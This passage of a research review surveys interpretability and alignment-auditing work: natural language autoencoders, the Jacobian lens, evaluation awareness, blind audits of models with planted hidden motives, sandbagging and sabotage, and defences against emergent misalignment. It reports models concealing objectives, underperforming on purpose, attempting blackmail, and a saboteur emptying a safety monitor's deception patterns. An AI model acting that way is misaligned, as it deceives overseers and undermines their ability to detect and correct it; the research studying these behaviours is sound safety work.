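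Researchers can also test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a rabbit and a carrot and edited the NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two resulting activations as a steering direction. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But this worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

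This edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided that problem with an edit that did not insert the answer. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the result, odd answers became much more common, so the edit probably changed something the model used to choose its answer. However, the model's behaviour in this test depended heavily on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce the set-up through the public version of the model.

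### Words an activation is poised to produce

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, does not need a second language model to write descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, the change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and at later ones. A *Jacobian* is a table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of numbers in the two vectors. The lens uses the average Jacobian over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

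J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this average and let the model's own output steps turn the result into a score for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits, norm is the usual rescaling, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form the *readout*. The older *logit lens* skips J_ℓ and applies W directly, which works in the last few layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

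The averaging determines what the lens measures. Suppose one unit of a direction raises the logit for "spider" by 3, 2 and 1 in three contexts. The average is 2, so "spider" can appear in the readout. If another direction raises the logit by 3 in one context and lowers it by 3 in another, the effects cancel. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache regard the averaging as the core of the method because it separates what the model is poised to report from what affects its output in only one context. The lens therefore measures *reportability*, what the model could put into words, and may miss other things the model represents and uses. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains mathematically why the average Jacobian is close to the best possible linear readout and how nonlinear effects make it less accurate.

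In one example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

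Only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at once. The team defines the *J-space* as all the vectors that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance, but it had a large effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They had split each item's vector into a part inside the J-space, with about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, replacing one item's J-space part with another's put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Some difference was expected, because the team had chosen the lens's directions for their effect on output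 words. The effect on intermediate steps such as "spider" is more surprising.

The team also ablated the J-space by removing the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning rather than its ability to state the answer.

Removing these directions across the widest band cut accuracy almost to zero on questions with an unstated step. Sonnet 4.5's summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those from the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model still did about as well as before at classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

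The team also compared the two kinds of task on a single Spanish passage by replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The readout contained "Spanish" during both tasks, so a word's presence there does not prove that the model is using it. An auditor could also miss a harmful habit that has become automatic enough to bypass the J-space.

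Dehaene and Naccache warn that a count of 25 active directions may overstate how many separate ideas the model represents at once, since several words can describe one object. Later tests by Gurnee and colleagues support this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at any one point, and one or two in any single layer.

The lens also lists words without showing how they are related, as in a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight". A concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. Some cases are therefore hard to interpret. In a test much like the one with 491 and 492, the readout included "hiding" before the tool had returned its wrong answer. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the system prompt, which described the tool calls as private. A reader who didn't know about the prompt could take the word as evidence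 of a plan to deceive.

### Measuring a belief nobody can observe

When an NLA's description refers to a safety test, researchers would like to know whether the model "believes" it is being tested. They can't check this directly, because the model may not mention the belief, and asking it afterwards could prompt it to look for clues it had not considered at the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied factors that should strengthen or weaken *evaluation awareness*, and checked whether the NLA's measurements changed accordingly.

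For each transcript, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response into descriptions, then had a language model grade them. If even one description clearly referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing test awareness. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model 97% of the time. All the results below are for Opus 4.6.

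| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Source of the transcript (tests or ordinary use) | Awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts |
| Activations (steering towards or away from awareness) | Awareness rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations |
| Prompts (rewriting them to look more realistic) | Awareness was equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within the noise |

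On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned being tested. The 4% figure for coding, which the team used as a rough noise floor, comes from 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude.

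These results show that the measurement responds to the right things, but each has another possible explanation. Test questions look different from ordinary requests, and rewriting the prompts changes their format too, so the NLA might be detecting format. The researchers designed the grader to ignore descriptions that mentioned only the format or subject, but that distinction is hard to make. One description they counted as aware said the text was consistent with a SWE-bench task. Steering avoids the problem of format, but it adds a direction for being tested to the activations the NLA reads, so the NLA's descriptions would probably mention testing even if the model drew no conclusion from that direction.

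The measurement can also miss awareness that the model states openly. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model mentioned it. The 50 sampled tokens were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement showed no sign of awareness.

The rates also don't measure how confident the model is that it is being tested, and they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged with 50 samples, and a 1% chance would raise that to about 39%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

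Gurnee and colleagues examined whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In the blackmail scenario, they removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Some fall was likely anyway, because those directions dispose the model to say such words. More informatively, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180 before the removal. Recognising the test therefore seems to have prevented some blackmail, although the model still refused in 93% of runs, often on ethical grounds.

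### Invented details and useful predictions

NLA descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model has read. When the model read a passage on Korean history, for example, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and look for independent evidence.

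Researchers can check a description's claims about the text, but not its claims about what the model was thinking. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of their claims. Some of these claims may have been right, because a correct claim about what the model expected next could still count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. Using only a description, a language model could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

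A false statement can help with reconstruction. In one example, the source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description contained several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The wrong names still indicate that the text has just given someone's real name, and they preserve some of its spelling. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their NLAs for Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or on how researchers count such claims.

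Lek and colleagues also point out that the usual reward ignores some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of the remaining possibilities is still zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before and the verbaliser gets no extra reward. Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. On three models, it kept most of the gains in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

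Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried a more direct correction. At the end of training, they briefly added a reward for claims a language model could verify in the text and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. They also tested whether NLAs reveal things a model knows but can't readily report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging a writer's age group, native language or historical period from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen just by reading the text, so an auditor with a stronger model may learn little extra from the NLA.

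More training did not always improve the NLAs. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, all scores rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs became better at revealing a secret word but worse at identifying a text's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise reports that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reconstruct the model's behaviour more accurately.

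An explanation should also help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour that arose without deliberate training. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the code did not follow. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts.

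For many such cases, the researchers gave a language model the transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some versions, the model could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models under study, including when models from other companies made the predictions. All three had helped in earlier audits of models with planted secrets, where the auditor needed to uncover a hidden fact or goal. Here, the transcript often already contained the relevant facts, and the difficulty was working out which ones mattered. The NLA's output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the resulting behaviour, but it explicitly described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of the cases where the change did alter the behaviour.

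## Blind audits of models with deliberately planted faults

To test auditing tools such as NLAs and SAEs, one team trains a model with a hidden flaw, and a second team tries to find the flaw without knowing what it is. The first team knows the flaw, so it can score the second team's answer. Nobody can do this for an ordinary model, because its faults are unknown. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

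### A hidden motive

The best-known planted fault comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). It involves the *reward model*, which predicts ratings in RLHF. Reward models make mistakes, and one that scores flattery too highly, for example, will train the main model to flatter. The team wanted a model that had learned about such mistakes and exploited them.

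Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the two stages of training. The model first trained on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases. Some are harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, while others are harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

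The team held back the other five biases to test whether the model had learned a general motive or 47 separate habits. A model with only habits would have no reason to act on a bias it had merely read about. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the faulty model from Llama 3.3 70B and ran this test. Rewarding the model for exploiting most of the biases also made it exploit the held-out ones more often. A model with this motive would have reason to hide it, since one of the invented biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in RLHF.

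*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four human teams audited the original model and three found the hidden objective. The interpretability work in that audit used an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents. Access to the training data mattered a great deal, because an auditor who thinks to search it for "reward model" will soon find the fictitious study.

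The auditors could also use tricks that avoid addressing the model as an assistant. When asked to write the user's next message, the original model revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples. When asked to continue a text about "the assistant", it did so in 11.4%, so ten independent attempts would produce at least one such sample about 70% of the time. Neither trick worked on the rebuilt model once it had been trained against attempts to extract a confession. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also reports that the rebuilt model admitted nothing when it was asked the paper's questions without the paper's method.

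The replication team then tried a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They ranked its latents by total activity on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and examined the top 20. One was active wherever the rebuilt model applied a bias, such as adding a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or using needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study.

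This suggests that the model had connected the separate biases internally. But in the original Llama model, the latent responded mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor reading its usual label would not have thought of reward models. The researchers recognised the pattern because they already knew the biases, and Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped an auditing team.

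### Automated auditors

People can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and four teams are too few to compare tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the people with a language model that can chat with the audited model, search its training data and inspect its latents. In one run, the latents suggested that the audited model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

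A single agent solved the hidden-motive audit in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. It usually failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Much of this gain could come from the extra attempts, since four independent runs at that 13% rate would include at least one success about 43% of the time, although the pooling step still has to select the right answer from among the wrong ones.

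The most useful tools were the SAE and a search function that finds training text by meaning. The two may do much the same job. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with an SAE whose training text lacked the invented documents. If the fictitious study appears often enough in its training text, an SAE can learn a latent for it, and the texts that activate this latent most will be the documents that reveal the fault. In that case, the SAE is a complicated way to search the training text and would be of little use against a fault that no document describes.

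### The same fault without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their 2026 rerun to address this problem. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general data that excluded the invented documents. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same planted motive. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, partly because it had no information about the original experiment.

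To succeed, an agent had to establish that the model knew its biases were a documented flaw of reward models. Listing odd habits was not enough. The table shows how adding each tool changed the success rate.

| Training text the agent could search | Adding an NLA | Adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit | No reliable improvement |
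| Pretraining and later training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical success without any training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Agents with the NLA were better only at finding that connection and did not find significantly more of the individual biases.

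Agents that could search only the pretraining text did better than agents that could search all the data. The first group searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once, while the second group assumed the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. When agents could find the documents this directly, the NLA was close to a distraction.

The NLA had advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might lack. The researchers trained it on activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The NLA also began as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned about the Oxford study. Its descriptions may therefore draw partly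 on this inherited knowledge as well as the activation. They can still help an auditor find the fault, but they are weaker evidence that the model was representing reward models while it wrote the recipe.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one planted fault cannot show which of them work in general. AuditBench has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. One model favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another flatters every user, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

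Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. They planted it with either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing it. To teach concealment, they collected conversations in which the model confessed and rewrote them without the confession. They trained half the models only on the rewritten versions and the other half with a stricter method that also penalised the original confessions. Before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained models to about 9%. Sheshadri and colleagues report confession rates of roughly 1% to 2% after the stricter method.

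The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times per audited model, for a total of 896 audits with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
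|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, having it write the user's message, or having it continue plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having it write the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
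| Having it continue plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for a technique, ran them all and returned the results. The technique was the same, so the improvement came from using it more often and with better inputs. Without the helper, the agent didn't use plain-text continuation at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Tools that use the model's internals helped only on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. There, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stricter concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools on both kinds of model. Activation oracles and one form of steering did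 best, while SAEs and the logit lens added little on any kind of model.

SAEs did help in some cases. In one, the planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. On an easy version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents for AI governance gave it a topic to ask about. Other tools worked better. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the techniques that used a helper model.

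Many of the tools had seemed more useful when the researchers tested them without an agent, by checking whether their output contained evidence of the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The SAE produced latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence, so the ranking of tools could change as models improve.

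### Comparing one model with others

Most latents in a suspect model have nothing to do with its fault. One way to narrow the search is to look for what the suspect has that other models lack. A *crosscoder* does this by training one dictionary on two models at once, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. Both models share the latents' strengths, z, but each has its own decoder:

h_before ≈ D_before z

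h_after ≈ D_after z

A latent belongs almost entirely to the new model if its direction has length 1 in the new decoder and 0.02 in the old one, while lengths of 1 and 0.9 mean that both models use it. The auditor has to choose a cut-off in between, and the L1 penalty can make shared latents look as if they belong to only one model. Comparing a third model also requires training a new crosscoder.

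Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, extend the comparison to a panel of four reference models. They train a shared dictionary on the panel once and label its latents. To audit a new model, they run the same text through the panel and the suspect, and fit only a linear decoder, D, that predicts the suspect's activations, h, from the panel's latents, z. They then train a small SAE on whatever remains:

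r = h − Dz

Anything the suspect shares with the panel should mostly disappear from r, leaving more room for what is unique to the suspect. To test this, the researchers planted three objectives in Mistral and in Qwen: promoting an invented dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. A latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three seeds per model. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th with an ordinary SAE and 9th with a crosscoder. The researchers did not run either method on Qwen.

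This was much easier than a blind audit. The researchers already had prompts that triggered the objective, and they ranked latents by how much more active each was in conversations that showed the objective than in control conversations. They had also trained the small SAE on those conversations, which raises the search-engine problem again. An auditor willing to read the top dozen latents would have found the objective with any of the three methods.

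The same method also found a pattern that nobody had planted. When Qwen was the suspect, the remaining latents included a group concerned with emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting public order before individual rights. The researchers chose political prompts on which Qwen always refused to engage or always argued from law and order. Suppressing the group lowered the refusals to 64% and the law-and-order arguments to 42%, and left answers on unrelated subjects such as mathematics and cooking essentially unchanged. Wu and Che describe this as a difference from the four reference models, all trained in the West, and not as a fault in Qwen. Other reference models might have shared the pattern, and the method would then have missed it. It likewise cannot reveal a fault that all the reference models share.

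### Suspects that may be innocent

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, as did the only model in the original audit, so an auditor could assume that every model was faulty and never be wrong. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that mixed faulty models with harmless ones. *Sandbagging* means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability, which could lead developers to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's red team trained two models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. It also trained three harmless models with distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives.

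The auditors had 160 person-hours to study conversations, try different prompts and apply probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones, so they would have scored better by accusing none. The sandbagging models had learned to imitate the answers of a real weaker model, so they just seemed less able. The probes correctly flagged one of them on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered the probes.

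In a second phase, the auditors had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance on that test. This revealed the model they had missed, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the final score was only two out of five. The teams tried SAEs after the answers were known and found them somewhat promising, but found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

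An audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the list of patterns the monitor used to recognise deception. An automated agent tested all five models, and a researcher then read its reports and some of the conversations. Within two hours, the researcher identified all five correctly without using any interpretability tools.

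The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but this evidence was lost in summaries of about 2,100 conversations. The audit probably succeeded where the sandbagging audit failed mainly because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The contrast suggests that an auditor's success depends at least as much on the fault as on the tools.

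### How planted faults differ from natural ones

AuditBench supports the same conclusion. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which way of planting faults, if any, produces faults that resemble natural ones.

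Natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, and an auditor can sometimes infer the examples from the change in activations. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of this trace, and a fault that developed gradually over a long and varied training run might leave none. But planted faults can also be unnaturally well hidden. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models could do so without reasoning about it. A model that sandbagged without such training might reveal this in its chain of thought.

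The instructions and scoring also make these audits unlike real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told their agents to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which revealed that the model was misaligned. AuditBench counts an audit as a success if one guess in ten is right. A developer who received ten guesses about a new model, nine of them wrong, would still have to do most of the work of identifying the real fault.

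Scores also depend on the grader. The grader from the 2025 audits gave too little credit to agents that had found the motive in the model's internals instead of its training data, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a rule to credit them properly. They adjusted the new grader until it agreed with their own judgement of 22 reports, then used that version for all runs. The new rule seems reasonable, but it favours the kind of evidence that an NLA provides. Because the grader and the auditor model both changed, the 2026 results can't be compared directly with the earlier rates of 13% and 42%. Those earlier rates may also be too high, because Bricken, Wang and colleagues had used the same audit to develop their agent.

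Sam Marks, who led the original audit, argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that auditing should become a field in which researchers measure progress by repeatable scores. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. The scores have helped researchers compare tools, and the tool-to-agent gap would have been hard to find without them. But researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an auditor could recognise a new kind.

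## Experiments that use a model's internals during training

Auditors look for faults after training, but researchers have also used SAEs, probes and steering directions during training to find out what a model is learning or to change what it learns.

### What bad advice teaches a model

In early 2025, researchers discovered that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues produced the same effect at OpenAI by training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and personal finance, using 6,000 examples per field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on good advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

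The problem also arose in feedback training. When the team rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in one field, it became misaligned in others. A reward is a single number and carries little information, so the team suspected that training had strengthened something the model already contained.

To find latents that control misalignment, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning, ranked the latents by how much their activity had increased, and steered with the top 1,000. Ten stood out because strengthening them made the original model misaligned and weakening them made the fine-tuned models behave better. The most powerful, which the team called "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others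 responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

A plausible explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of characters, some of whom give bad advice on purpose. Making such a character more active helps the model predict bad advice about cars, but the character behaves badly on other subjects too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models and traced them to web texts about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the persona representation before any misaligned version of the model exists, which also suggests that fine-tuning strengthens the representation rather than creating it.

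The toxic persona latent gave an early warning of misalignment: it was already clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues knew which latent to watch because they had already studied misaligned models. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but a developer who didn't suspect the problem would have had to recognise them in that list.

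Reversing the misalignment took little data. The team took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Both used ordinary fine-tuning, without the SAE's latents. The team used the SAE for early warning of misalignment and to explain why narrow training had such broad effects.

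Developers can also inspect the data for feedback training before they use it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to find concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, a common open dataset. This led them to discover that feedback training on Dolci had the side effect of making the model easier to jailbreak.

### Adding a trait to keep a model from learning it

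In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors proposed a way to prevent such changes. They first compute a *persona vector* for a trait by taking the model's average activations on replies that show the trait and subtracting its average activations on replies that show the opposite. In *preventative steering*, a developer adds this vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning, which strengthens the unwanted trait, such as evil, while the model learns, and then removes the vector afterwards.

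To see why this can work, suppose that predicting a set of cruel replies requires an activation of 3 along the "evil" direction, and the model's weights currently supply 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply 3, and that change remains after training. If the developer instead adds 3 during training, the activation is already at the required level, so training doesn't push the weights to change in that direction. When the developer stops adding 3 after training, the activation returns to 0. If the developer adds 5, training pushes the weights to supply −2, and the model ends up further from the trait than it started.

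In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) looked for this push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by measuring the direction in which training on evil replies would move the model's activations. This direction pointed slightly towards the evil direction without the added vector (average cosine similarity 0.012) and away from it with the vector (−0.021).

They also forced the push to point away from evil, which kept the model's evil score at 0.5 out of 100 after training on evil replies, compared with 90.0 normally. But when they deleted the push along that direction, the score still reached 89.6. Training must therefore be able to teach the trait through other directions, so the one-dimensional example is only part of the explanation.

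After training on the most extreme replies, the model scored 91.7 for evil without a defence and 33.3 with preventative steering. On milder replies, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. To test whether steering also blocked harmless learning, the researchers rewrote the extreme replies in capital letters, a habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. Preventative steering lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5, but it also lowered the share of text in capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but also most of the use of capitals.

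*Inoculation prompting*, which doesn't use the model's internals, did about as well as preventative steering. Developers add a request for the bad trait to the prompt during fine-tuning and leave it out afterwards. This reduced the evil score to 31.5, with a similar drawback (54.8% capitals). Preventative steering had a clear advantage only when the model was already evil before the defended training began. In that case, steering left the evil score 61 points lower than ordinary training did, while the prompts Grant and colleagues used lowered it by less than 1 point.

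Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. The first column of results is for a 7-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on harmful legal advice. The second is for a 3-billion-parameter model they trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, starting from an accuracy of 66.3%.

| Defence during training | Misaligned replies to general questions | Maths accuracy |
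|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 90.7% |
| Preventative steering | 1.0% | 38.3% |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs | 2.2% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5% | 91.0% |
| Mixing in 5% ordinary safe examples | 2.3% | 91.3% |

Across four harmful datasets, preventative steering reduced misaligned replies by an average of 96.6%. Models could still learn harmless tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese, through supervised fine-tuning. But in reinforcement learning, preventative steering left the model worse at maths than before training, and even a weaker setting prevented any improvement. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, which the steering vector distorts, while supervised fine-tuning provides the answers in advance. The failure is relevant to any plan to combine preventative steering with RLHF.

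Kaczér and colleagues had the best overall results when they chose safe examples that misaligned models predicted much less well than an aligned model did. Adding 5% of these cut misaligned replies by 94.3% and let the models learn their tasks normally. Each fine-tuning score comes from a single run, so small differences between methods may not be meaningful.

### Removing a direction or blocking its growth

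*Concept ablation fine-tuning* (CAFT) does the reverse of preventative steering. At every step of training, it removes the part of the activation, h, that lies along an unwanted direction, d, of length 1:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Anything the earlier layers write along the direction d is removed before the later layers can read it, so strengthening that signal can't improve the model's predictions. Adding the trait and removing it can therefore have the same benefit, because in both cases the weights don't need to supply the trait to fit the data.

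Training may still teach the behaviour through directions that the developer has not removed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested CAFT on the biases that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations, and found that it reduced them modestly but left substantial bias. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT offers a better trade-off between learning a task and avoiding emergent misalignment than the paper's own remedy, which is to stop training early. But CAFT requires interpretability work on each model, whereas stopping early requires only regular tests. On average, the models in that study had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before misalignment appeared.

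Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, measured the costs of a related method in more detail. Instead of deleting directions, they penalised the growth of selected SAE latents:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of ReLU(z − z₀)²

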